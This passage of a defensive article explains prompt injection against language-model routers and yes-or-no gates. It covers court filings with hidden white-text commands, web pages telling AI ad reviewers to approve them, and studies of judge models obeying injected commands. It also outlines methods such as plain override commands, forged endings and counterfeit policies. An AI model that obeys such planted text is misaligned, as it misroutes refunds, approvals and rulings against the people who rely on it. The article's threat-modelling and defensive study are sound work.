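# Prompt injection against language models that route requests or make yes-or-no decisions

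## What a decision router is and why its input can steer it

A decision router is a language model whose answer, chosen from a fixed set, determines which program or person handles a request next. Developers use one when requests arrive in ordinary language and the software could handle each one in several ways. The router reads the request and picks a branch, which is one of the paths the request can take next, but does not answer the request itself. Prompt injection is text supplied as data that a model treats as instructions or as part of its own rules. Anyone who can write text that a router reads can try to use prompt injection to send a request down a branch they choose.

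Some routers choose which language model will answer. Large models cost more and respond more slowly than small ones, so a company that sends every question to its largest model wastes money on easy questions. In NVIDIA's *LLM Router*, an example program for developers, a small language model (Qwen 1.7B) identifies the intent of each query, and the router returns the name of a suitable model. Other routers choose a department, a tool or an agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself). Microsoft's November 2026 post *Introducing Microsoft-Decision-1.1* gives the example of a customer who writes "I was charged twice for my subscription". The software has to send this message to billing, technical support or account management before anything replies.

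A router with only two answers, allow or refuse, is a gate. A spam filter is a familiar example, and Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, lists spam detection among the natural uses for the newest routing models. Gates also control access to software that can do damage. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog who describes using a model to score the risk of commands that AI agents generate. A program that uses those scores to block every command above a given level is a gate.

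A production router may combine a model's reading of the text with other signals. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that uses eleven kinds of signal. Ordinary code computes some of them in under a millisecond, including the query's keywords, language and length, and the role attached to the user's login. Trained classifiers compute others, such as subject and difficulty, in 10 to 120 milliseconds, and Boolean rules turn the signals into a decision. To judge difficulty, the system compares the query with stored hard and easy examples, and labels it hard if its highest similarity score among the hard examples exceeds its highest among the easy ones by more than a set value. Whoever writes the query therefore has some influence over every signal computed from its wording, but can't change the role by rewording the query, because the role comes from the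 user's credentials.

### The path of one request

Long before the customer who paid twice sends a message, the developer writes the rules, which consist of a question and its possible answers. *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, reproduces an example from Microsoft's documentation. The question is which team should handle a ticket, and the possible answers are billing (for charges, invoices and refunds), engineering (for bugs, errors and outages) and support (for how-to and account questions). These rules stay the same for every ticket.

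The program then inserts the customer's message next to the rules. This text is untrusted, meaning the developer did not write it and cannot know what it will contain. Software converts the rules and the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers, and the model receives them as one sequence. At each layer of the network, a token's representation takes in information from other tokens (in most language models, from the ones before it). The model's internal state at the end of the sequence therefore depends on the rules and the message together.

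From that state the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each allowed answer. An ordinary chat model does this as a by-product of writing: it scores every token that could come next, and the program can look only at the ones that stand for allowed answers. Raw scores have no natural unit. To turn them into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. With two answers, the calculation reduces to

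`p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s_yes - s_no))`

where s_yes and s_no are the two raw scores. If "yes" scores 2 points more than "no", the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^-2), or about 0.88. If "yes" scores 1 point less, the probability is 1/(1 + e^1), or about 0.27. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 10 give the same 0.88 as scores of 2 and 0. The same difference taken the other way round, s_no minus s_yes, is the logit gap. Its sign fixes the answer whenever the program simply accepts the likelier of the two.

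Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold set by the developer, and takes one branch if the score is above it and another if it is below. A cautious developer will set the threshold well above one half, so a request can fail even when "yes" is the more likely answer.

| s_yes − s_no | p(yes) | Gate with threshold 0.5 | Gate with threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.27 | refuse | refuse |
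| 2 | 0.88 | allow | refuse |
| 3 | 0.95 | allow | allow |

A threshold of 0.9 requires a lead of about 2.2 points. A request that starts at −1 therefore needs added text worth a little over 1 point to pass the laxer gate and about 3.2 points to pass the stricter one. These amounts are the same whether the points come from a relevant fact about the customer's problem or from a sentence that imitates the developer's rules.

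### Instructions and data in one sequence

In direct injection, the person making the request types the hostile text. The customer with the double charge might add a paragraph, formatted like the developer's notes, about where such tickets belong. In indirect injection, somebody plants the text in a document, page or message that the router reads, and the person making the request may know nothing about it. Box, which stores documents for businesses, uses a model to classify files and route them to the next step. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* reports that Box tested this on 30 certificates of insurance. An employee may well upload such a certificate, but an outside firm wrote it, and whatever that firm put in the file reaches the router with the employee's request.

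A program that looks up customers in a database can reliably prevent a similar problem by sending the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate channel for the customer's message. Developers can put special marker tokens around the message, label it as coming from a customer, and choose a model trained to give the developer's text precedence. These steps make the message less likely to steer the answer, but the model learned that precedence from training examples, and it may not hold for text that differs from them. Nothing in the computation prevents tokens in the message from affecting the answer the way tokens in the rules do.

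The developer also can't remove the message's influence, because a router that ignored its input would send every ticket to the same team. The router should treat the message as evidence about the customer's problem, but never about how routing works. Even a person can find it hard to tell these apart. If a customer writes that someone on the phone told them to ask for the refunds desk, the sentence contains both a fact and a routing instruction, and the customer may be honest.

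Routers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. PyTorchKR reports that Microsoft tested the general accuracy of decision models on 36 benchmarks with a total of 147,137 questions, and that Jev, the model that started this product category, was right 82.3% of the time on average. Ordinary errors are unintended and come from an unclear message, an unclear rule or a weakness in the model. An attacker, however, wants a particular branch, can reword and resend the request until the router picks it, and can then reuse the wording that worked. An error rate measured on honest requests is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. Both an error and an attack may leave the same log entry, such as a ticket in the wrong queue, so it is easy to mistake an attack for an ordinary error.

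A jailbreak is text that gets a model to break restrictions its maker trained into it, usually so that it will write something harmful. With injection against a router, the output can be a harmless word like "billing", and the damage comes from what the surrounding program does next. Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot behind a gate must first get the message past the gate, so one message can contain a passage for each model. Liu and colleagues put jailbreak detection ahead of the model that answers. Microsoft's documentation, in PyTorchKR's summary, lists "does this document contain a prompt injection?" among the questions a developer might put to a decision model. A gate that checks for such attacks routinely receives hostile text.

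### The decision models of autumn 2026

Any language model can serve as a router. Developers can also buy decision models, which return probabilities for preset answers instead of text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in mid-September 2026. A developer sends Jev a "state", which is the text or record to judge, and one or more questions about it. Willison describes three kinds of question. For a Noul question (short for Bernoulli, as in the distribution), Jev returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. For a Choice question, it returns one option from a list, with a probability for every option. For a Score question, it returns a position on a scale whose levels the developer has described in words.

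*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives Jev's price as 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, compares that response time with 3 to 329 seconds for leading text-writing models, which have to produce their answers one token at a time. The low price gives attackers more places to try, largely regardless of Jev's design, because developers can now afford to use a model's judgement where they would once have written a plain rule or done without. A single agent's workflow can contain hundreds of such decisions, according to Microsoft, and an attacker can try to steer any that read outside text.

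An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces a sample response to a ticket from a customer who has been unable to connect a payment account for three days and is losing sales. Asked which team should respond, Jev gives technical a probability of 0.840, billing 0.159 and sales 0.001. If these probabilities come from the usual calculation (TypeSafe has not published how Jev calculates them), technical leads billing by about 1.7 points of raw score. The response also includes a separate confidence figure of 0.596. With a threshold of 0.7, code that tests the probability would route this ticket automatically, while code that tests the confidence would send it to a person.

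Competitors followed within weeks:

- Cloudflare released Clef and a smaller version, Clef-flash, on October 1, and Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) describes both as open source. In Cloudflare's own test Clef had a median delay of 209.3 milliseconds against 524.1 for Jev, according to Blanco (2026), in *Cloudflare lanza Clef, su modelo de decisión open source*, who warns readers that the figures are the vendor's.
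- OpenAI's Decisions API, which OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) made generally available on October 22, runs on the company's GPT-6 Luna. It has the same three question types as Jev, also accepts images, and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, as Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes.
- Microsoft-Decision-1, from October 9, takes requests in Jev's format at Jev's price; version 1.1 followed on November 18 and added image input.
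- Liquid AI sells d1, which copies Jev's interface, and has published the weights of a version called d1-3B.
- Kev is an open-weight imitation of Jev in three sizes.
- H2O-Lightning-4B is another open-weight decision model, and one of those in Microsoft's comparison.

Rankings of these products depend on who compiles them. Microsoft's comparison put its Decision-1 first with 83.5%, just ahead of Jev. On JevBench, an independent leaderboard, the October 10 figures had Jev at 77.1, OpenAI at 73.5 and Decision-1 at 70.8, which placed Microsoft seventh of fourteen, as PyTorchKR points out. Version 1.1 of Decision-1 averaged 78.8% in a later and larger Microsoft test of 102 benchmarks. The two Microsoft tests used different sets of questions, so the lower score does not show a decline.

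Several of these models are ordinary language models with further training. Microsoft made Decision-1 from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*), and version 1.1 from a Gemma 4 model. Kev is also based on Qwen. Jev's inner workings are less certain because TypeSafe has released neither its weights nor a model card, which customarily describes a model's design and limits (Botmonster Tech, 2026, *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how*).

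The most detailed outside account of Jev's design is Hume's *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (2026). Hume sent Jev about 10,000 API calls, measured how response times changed with input length, tested the effect of reordering the questions, and compared the results with TypeSafe's public documentation and earlier research. Hume infers that Jev is a standard transformer, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, with the text-writing stage removed. In this design, the model encodes the state once. Each question then gets its own branch of computation, which can draw on the state but not on the other questions, and a final component turns the result directly into probabilities. Hume calls the reconstruction speculative. Response times can rule out some designs, but several designs could produce the same times. The least certain part of the reconstruction is the suggestion that only a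 portion of the network is active for any one input. The shared state and the direct probabilities have better support.

If Hume is right about the shared state, hostile text in the state would be available to every question. Jev's interface keeps the state and the questions in separate fields, which looks like the way a database separates commands from values. In the inferred design, that separation ends at the interface, because each question's branch draws on the state as it builds its answer. The design isolates the questions only from each other.

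### What "can't hallucinate" guarantees

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", a claim that rests on its fixed output type. The developer defines the possible answers in advance, and Jev returns one of them or a number on a defined scale, so it never makes a type error, such as returning a paragraph where the program expected a number or naming a department that does not exist. Almeida points out that a single counter-example would refute this. The claim is believable as a statement about form, and a fixed form is useful because a chat model asked to pick one of three teams can return a fourth team or an apology, which the developer has to write code to catch.

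Hallucination usually means a plausible but false answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, describes asking three popular chat models for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, all wrong. If a developer offered a decision model only those three titles, it would have to return one of them, and the answer would be valid, come with a probability, and still be false. Adding "none of these" would give the model a correct option, but whether the model chose it would depend on its accuracy. Neely (2026) raises roughly this objection in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, arguing that once a model can return only fixed labels, the absence of hallucinations is close to true by definition.

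Some wrong answers are predictable. Botmonster Tech reports that TypeSafe acknowledges in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Jev still gives well-formed answers to questions that require these skills. In one experiment that Willison collects, Jev works out how many spaces to add to a piece of text by choosing from a list of zero to ten, and its reply is always on the list. Similarly, a shop that asks Jev whether a purchase falls within a 30-day return period will get a well-formed probability, even though the question requires comparing two dates. Ordinary code should do that comparison.

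TypeSafe's second claim, that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, does concern correctness. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct. This would help anyone setting a threshold, but calibration is an average over a collection of inputs, and it can hold for one collection and fail for another. Smith therefore advises companies to test it on their own labelled data before relying on it. Calibration is especially likely to fail on an attacker's messages, because the attacker keeps the wordings that produce a high number for the wrong branch and discards the rest. Among the messages that get through, a score of 0.9 may go with an answer that is nearly always wrong. Karo and ToxSec, in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, warn that Jev can be confidently wrong and that attackers have every reason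 to manipulate what it reads.

The fixed type ensures that the program never receives an answer it has no branch for. Injection can still succeed, because the attacker wants a valid but wrong answer, such as "billing" where the rules call for "support", or "allow" where they call for "refuse". These answers pass every type check. They also come without explanation, as Rao (2026) complains in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, so the program has only the number to judge them by.

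## Working out who gains from a wrong decision

Because the damage depends on what the program does next, a model that is safe enough for sorting newsletters may be far too easy to steer for paying out money. A developer can find the dangerous decisions before trying a single attack, by taking the branches one at a time and asking four questions about each:

1. Who writes the text that the router reads?
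2. Who gains if the router wrongly opens this branch (sends a request there that belongs elsewhere), and who gains if it wrongly closes it (keeps out a request that belongs there)?
3. Can anyone undo the result?
4. Would anyone notice?

In an invented example, an online shop's router reads 10,000 customer messages a day, 10 of them hostile. The router has four branches. The first pays an automatic refund of up to $100. The second changes the customer's account, for instance by replacing the email address. The third passes the message to a human agent, and the fourth discards it, which is the right treatment for spam.

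Each message goes down exactly one branch, so a misrouted message reaches a branch it shouldn't and also misses the one it should have reached. With four branches there are 12 possible mistakes (three wrong branches for each of the four right ones), and only some of them are useful to an attacker.

| Branch | Who gains if it opens wrongly | Who gains if it closes wrongly | Can the shop undo it? | Who would notice? |
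| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic refund | A customer who is owed nothing | An outside seller who would have to bear the refund | Rarely, once the money has left | Nobody, unless the shop checks its refunds |
| Account change | A thief taking over somebody's account | A thief who already has the account and wants to keep the owner out | Partly, though goods or credit may be gone | The owner, perhaps days later |
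| Human agent | Someone who wants the staff overloaded | A fraudster whose story a person would doubt | Yes, at the cost of staff time | The agent who opens the message |
| Discard | Someone who wants a complaint to disappear | A spammer | Yes, if the shop keeps the message | Only the customer who gets no reply |

The account change is probably a more dangerous branch than the refund. A wrongful refund costs at most $100, but a thief who replaces the email address on an account can reset the password and spend whatever is stored there. Wrongful refunds are harder to notice, though, because only the recipient knows that the refund was wrong, whereas the owner of a stolen account will complain.

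### Whose text reaches the router

The customer writes the message, but the router may also read earlier emails in the thread, a courier's note or an attached invoice. The developer should trace each of these back to whoever can change it. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees most of the country's courts, and its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) lists the places in a court file where somebody could put instructions for an AI system. They include the body of a petition, attachments, comments, file metadata, invisible layers, images that software converts to text, and the reference collections that a system searches for context. Most of these also exist in a shop's files.

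Suppose the shop also sells goods for outside sellers, and its router receives the product description along with each complaint. A seller could add a passage to the description saying where such complaints belong, and the router would receive it whenever a customer complained about the product. The victim would be the customer, whose message was honest.

It helps to list the fields that no outsider can write, such as the price paid and the delivery date in the shop's own database. Authorisation, in which ordinary code checks whether a user may perform an action, has to be based on those fields.

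### When the attacker wants a refusal

Some people gain from a "no". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, searched its web traffic data for pages with text addressed to AI systems. In about 8% of the cases it found, site owners were trying to stop AI assistants from processing their own pages, sometimes by deliberately setting off the assistants' safety filters. An attacker who wants someone else's request refused has to get text into it, which a seller could do through the product description. If the shop puts a gate in front of its router to reject anything that looks like prompt injection, a seller can plant such a passage in the description, and the gate will reject honest complaints.

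Flooding the human queue takes less skill. Suppose the shop's agents can answer 500 messages a day and honest customers already send them 450. If an attacker sends 100 confusing complaints a day that do need a person, the backlog reaches 50 messages by the first evening and 350 after a week. The router has sent every message to the right place, so making it more accurate wouldn't help.

The attacker may want the delay itself, or may want tired reviewers. An agent who is 350 messages behind is more likely to let through a fraudulent request that a careful agent would question. The CNJ warns that human review of AI output can become a formality when there are many cases, unless the reviewer gets the sources, the logs and the suspicious passages marked.

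### What a 2% success rate costs

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the decision he wanted. With it, the developer can put a rough price on each branch:

`expected loss = hostile messages × attack success rate × loss per success`

If 2% of attempts on the refund branch succeed and each success wins the full $100, the shop's 10 hostile messages a day cost it an average of 10 × 0.02 × $100, or $20 a day. That is one wrongful refund every five days, and $7,300 a year. Many shops would accept that loss. A filter that wrongly stopped 1% of the 9,990 honest messages would turn away about 100 customers a day to save $20.

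Attackers, however, choose how many hostile messages to send. A script that sends 1,000 costs the shop 1,000 × 0.02 × $100, or $2,000, even if the router stays the same. At Jev's price of 4.2 cents per million tokens, the shop would pay about two cents to process the whole batch if the rules and each message together take 500 tokens.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Some successes will bring less than $100, and a daily limit on refunds would cap the loss whatever the model answered. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again, and those later messages will succeed far more often than 2% of the time.

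Each branch needs its own loss figure. If a stolen account cost the shop and its customer a combined $1,500, 10 attempts a day on the account branch at the same 2% success rate would cost $300 a day, 15 times as much as the refunds. Overall accuracy would not show such differences, because one wrongful refund every five days is only 0.002% of the shop's messages.

### Hidden text in court filings

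Any such estimate depends on how many people will try. Some of the best-documented attempts come from courts, because judges who find hidden text describe it in public rulings. The usual method is white text on a white background. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that this can work because most AI systems extract the characters in a file and largely ignore their colour and size. The model therefore receives words that a person reading the page can't see.

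In July 2026, a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer in Connecticut's Superior Court filed a motion for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond properly. The chief clerk had already denied such a request. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, found several notes to AI systems in the motion, in white 3-point type, with instructions for any model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's denial. Someone at the court had noticed that two of the plaintiff's filings contained more white space than the others.

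The hidden text changed no ruling. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order of August 6, in which the judge wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings. The plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's AI systems, and argued to Koebler that nobody would discover the instruction if the court used no such system. A person discovered it even though the court used none. According to the judge's list, which Masnick and Moody reproduce, the plaintiff hid text or a link in three more filings after the court's warning, two of them on the morning of the hearing, and explained these as a joke.

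The judge didn't believe the audit story. As a sanction, the court withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, leaving only paper filing. The penalty is mild, but it addresses the offence because white text can't be seen on paper.

The judge also pointed out a gap in Connecticut's new court rule on AI. The rule requires people to verify what an AI tool produces before they file it, so it doesn't address a person who corrupts what somebody else's tool reads. A program that checks only whether a router's answer is on the list of allowed answers has a similar gap.

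In a Brazilian case from May 2026, two lawyers filed an employment claim worth R$842,500 at a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. Their petition contained a sentence in white text on a white background that told any AI system to answer the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other instructions it had. Only a defendant answers a petition, so the most likely target was the defendant's drafting software, although the court thought the lawyers were also targeting its own tools. The lawyers stood to gain from a weak answer by their opponent, who would have signed it without knowing why it was weak.

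The court fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250, or roughly $16,000 according to Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026). The court found no concrete harm. The hidden sentence had no answer to weaken because the defendant never filed one, which is also why the court granted part of the claim. According to Sagin, the court ruled that the offence was complete once the command was in the filed document, whether or not any software read it.

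Accounts differ on who found the sentence. Sagin credits the court, which noticed something odd and changed the colour of the text. The AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the regional labour court that developed Galileu, an AI tool for labour judges, credits the tool. Jetstream Security, which sells AI security products, also credits Galileu, citing a Brazilian news report that it raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Both accounts could be true if the software raised the alert and the judge then looked. The difference matters to anyone who builds such systems, because only the account crediting Galileu would be evidence that an automatic check caught a real attempt.

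More Brazilian cases followed quickly:

- Two judges in the state of Minas Gerais found hidden instructions in May, as Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, reports. One lawyer had put text in the footers of an appeal so that AI summaries would always favour the client. Another had told the court's tool to grant requests without careful analysis. Both received fines, and the judges referred them to the bar association and the police.
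- Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, adds cases from São Paulo and Paraíba.
- In the first case at the Supreme Court, in September, the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. Justice Cristiano Zanin, who voted for a fine, denied using AI to prepare votes.
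- On October 1, Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported a fine of R$5,000 by Justice Alexandre de Moraes. The lawyer was defending someone accused over the attacks of January 8, 2023 on Brazil's government buildings.

Ferraz reports that the Superior Court of Justice, which sits just below the Supreme Court for most matters, had identified at least 11 affected cases by early June. By November 11 it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. The rise may come partly from more lawyers hiding commands and partly from more people looking for them, but the two totals don't show how much each contributed. They also count cases and filings with hidden commands, not decisions that the commands changed.

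Most of these lawyers were targeting software that summarises or drafts, so the cases are better evidence of motive than of how easily a router can be manipulated. But courts do use routers. Sagin notes that Brazil's Supreme Court has used a system called Victor since 2018 to sort appeals by legal theme, and the CNJ lists a change in a case's priority as a possible effect of hidden text. Masnick and Moody quote the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who warned about a year before the Connecticut case that invisible instructions could "nudge a triage system". They also report that when lawyers tried hidden text on several AI models, only some of the models pointed it out.

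### Hidden text on web pages

Unit 42's main case, reported in December 2025, is a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Advertising networks use AI systems to decide whether to accept such pages. This one contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement and that the reviewer should approve it too. Unit 42 counted 24 separate attempts in the page, including text of zero size, text far outside the visible area, and text that a script assembled only after the page had loaded. The attacker had numbered the methods in the code. The attacker apparently didn't know which one would get through and was able to try them all at once.

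The answers to the four questions show why an advertiser might try prompt injection. The advertiser writes everything the gate reads, earns money from each buyer if the gate approves the advertisement, and loses little if it doesn't. A network can take the advertisement down later, but it can't easily recover the buyers' money, and it may learn of the mistake only when they complain.

Unit 42 calls this case a real-world "bypass" of advertising review in its heading, but writes below it that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an advertising checker in use. This case is a well-documented attempt by someone with an obvious financial motive.

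Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of what Unit 42 found. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce something irrelevant, such as a recipe for flan. Unit 42 counts this aim among the playful or protective uses. Another 14.2% were instructions to destroy data. Other pages tried to make an AI agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes, or write only praise for a spa. Unit 42 rates the severity of a case by what its author wanted, because it has little information about which texts worked. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no system with a database reads it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious.

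Text addressed to AI isn't always hostile, either. Unit 42 opens its article by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A crude search for pages containing orders to AI would also count that article.

The evidence on hiring and academic review is thinner. Unit 42 mentions "hire me" prompts in résumés and manipulated reviews of academic papers among earlier real-world cases, which it considers low in impact or anecdotal. Its own example is a personal website with transparent, off-screen text instructing an AI system to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified. Unit 42 found the text but reports no employer whose decision the text changed.

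This sort of attack may do more harm than the label "low impact" suggests. If a model picks ten applicants for a company to interview, an applicant who gets in by injection displaces the person who would have been tenth. That person receives an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect an attack. The same happens when a paper accepted through injection takes another's place at a conference with limited room.

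### Successes that nobody would report

Hidden text did not change the decision in any of the cases with a known outcome. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there is less reason to look for hidden text when a summary or routing decision comes out the way whoever hid the text wanted. In Connecticut, a reader noticed white space, and the court had no AI reviewer to deceive. In Parauapebas, a person or some software noticed the text before it had done any harm. The CNJ notes that a summary can appear impartial and still reflect an instruction hidden in the file. A routing decision gives a reader even less to go on, since "billing" looks the same whether or not hidden text influenced it.

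The methods of discovery are also more likely to catch hidden text than visible text. Every court case described here involved hidden text, which is suspicious in itself once somebody finds it. Sagin notes that Brazil's courts keep billions of documents as plain text, so a later audit could easily find old attempts. Justice Luis Felipe Salomão, quoted by Bonin, says that all the systems in daily use have barriers against this fraud. But a search for white letters misses anything written in black, and plain visible text was the most common way to deliver an injection in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. A customer writing to the shop doesn't need to hide anything, because no person reads the message before the router does.

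The shop's own records would have the same gap. At 10 hostile messages a day and a 2% success rate, the shop pays 73 wrongful refunds a year, and its log records each one like any other refund. An employee who reviewed a random 1% of refunds would see a wrongful one about once every 500 days. The employee would then have to recognise it, perhaps from a polite message falsely claiming that a kettle arrived broken.

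## Attacks written in ordinary language

The customer who lies about a broken kettle needs no technical knowledge. Four other methods of attack need little more than ordinary language. An attacker can give the router a command, fake its rules, forge the end of the customer's text, or write one of the options the router chooses from. Each method exploits something different, so a defence against one may do nothing against another. Attackers can also combine them in one message.

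### A plain command

In the simplest attack, the attacker tells the router what to decide. A customer asking a shop about a late parcel might add a sentence telling the router to choose the refund branch. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, but the models can't reliably tell the developer's instructions from the customer's. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), calls this a "fundamental limitation".

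Much of the evidence on how often commands work comes from model judges, which are language models that score a text or pick the better of two. A judge resembles a router because it reads untrusted text and returns an answer from a fixed set. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested five judges on four tasks: predicting which answer people prefer, rating responses to search queries, comparing answers on a general benchmark called MT-Bench, and reviewing code. They took 50 examples of each task, recorded the judge's normal output, and then tried four attacks:

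- The plain command told the judge to disregard its instructions and give a particular score.
- The long-word attack put a string of rare, very long words before a command.
- The contextual attack began with relevant-looking text, broke the format, and ended with a command.
- The search attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a text and keeps the versions that work best.

An attempt succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

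| Judge | Plain command | Long words | Contextual | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The plain command did surprisingly well. On the smaller Gemma model it came within about seven points of the search attack's 73.8%, the highest rate in the study. On Llama it beat the search attack, although Maloyan and Namiot write that the search attack won on every model. The long words made a command less effective on all five judges. Maloyan and Namiot took them from the winning entry in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, but that competition rewarded essays that made several judges disagree, so an attack could win by fooling one judge and failing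 on another.

These rates probably overstate how often the attacks would succeed against a router. In the study, an attack that raises a score from 3 to 5 counts as a success, but a gate that requires a 9 would still refuse. Maloyan and Namiot separately report how often the plain command changed a verdict, which ranged from 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.2% for Llama. They also tested attackers who could alter the judge's instructions, which the shop's customers can't do. On average, the plain command succeeded 42.3% of the time for attackers who could write only the submitted text and 58.7% of the time for those who could alter the instructions.

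The study's averages are also slightly inconsistent. The plain command averages about 49% across the five models and about 51% across the four tasks, though both figures should cover the same 1,000 attempts. The gap is too small to change the conclusion that a one-sentence command often worked on these models. All five models are now old, and none is a decision model.

Success also depended on what the model was judging. The plain command worked in 63.4% of attempts on the human-preference task and 38.9% on code review. Maloyan and Namiot suggest this may be because preferences are more subjective. If the same holds for routers, a model that judges whether a customer is upset enough to need a human agent would be easier to steer than one that judges whether a message mentions a parcel.

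A related experiment found a far lower rate. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, asked two small open-weight models to judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They added a handwritten sentence to one answer, urging the judge to prefer it. The sentence changed the verdict in the attacker's favour in 5.1% of attempts on one model and 5.4% on the other, compared with 1.2% and 1.5% for random text of similar length. Text found by automated search succeeded in more than 30% of attempts.

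Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap between 5% and 60%. The lower figures count only changes of verdict in the attacker's favour, whereas the higher ones also count changes of score. It may be harder to disturb a choice between two answers than a score for one answer, and Maloyan and Namiot say earlier research also found this pattern. The wording differed too, since one sentence urged a preference and the other told the judge to abandon its instructions. A developer therefore can't apply either experiment's success rate to a router with a different question, model and threshold.

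### Commands in exam files

When a language model judges which of two essays is better, an injected command might succeed only because the essays are close in quality. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, mostly avoided this problem by asking for sums such as 1 + 2. They put each question in a PDF, either as multiple choice or as a true-or-false statement, and added a line at the top asking any language model to skip the question and give a particular answer. The line was in black text in some files and in white text on a white background in others.

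In one multiple-choice test, Guo and colleagues named five different wrong answers in turn. GPT-4o gave the named answer all five times, whether the text was black or white. DeepSeek-V3 did so all five times with black text and never with white. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so three times with black text and once with white, and in several other cases it chose no option.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both answered correctly when the file contained no command, so the command changed an answer they could otherwise get right. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which called "1+2=3" false even without an attack. The results also list only one answer for each combination of model, colour and command, so they are better evidence that a command can change an answer than of how often it does.

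Two of the five wrong answers, E and Z, weren't among the options in the file, but GPT-4o gave them anyway. A decision model couldn't have returned E or Z, but it could still have returned A.

Guo and colleagues also tried three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. On a true-or-false question, none of the three adopted a wrong answer from white text. With black text, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each adopted both wrong answers they were given, and OpenAI's o3 adopted neither. Reasoning helped some models in some cases, but decision models are fast partly because they skip written reasoning, so a developer shouldn't expect them to gain this protection.

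A two-sentence warning to ignore misleading instructions in the PDF and answer correctly stopped the attack on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the instruction in black text. The warning suited this attack because the injected text was obviously an instruction, but an attacker who expects such a warning can write text that doesn't look like one.

### A counterfeit policy

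A counterfeit policy is attacker text that imitates the router's decision rules. The customer with the late parcel might add a paragraph formatted like a page from the shop's handbook, with a heading and a short list of categories. One entry would assign delays of more than two days to the refund branch. The paragraph contains no instruction to ignore anything.

The attack exploits the router's main task, which is to apply a policy to a message. Training a model to refuse commands from customers may not help, because the model can treat the false policy as additional guidance on the question the developer asked. The attacker doesn't have to contradict the real rules if those rules leave something undefined. For example, if the rules send "serious delivery problems" to refunds without saying what counts as serious, a false policy could supply the definition.

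Developers can't discard every passage that resembles a rule, because honest customers quote the shop's returns policy, often correctly, and contracts and insurance certificates consist largely of rules.

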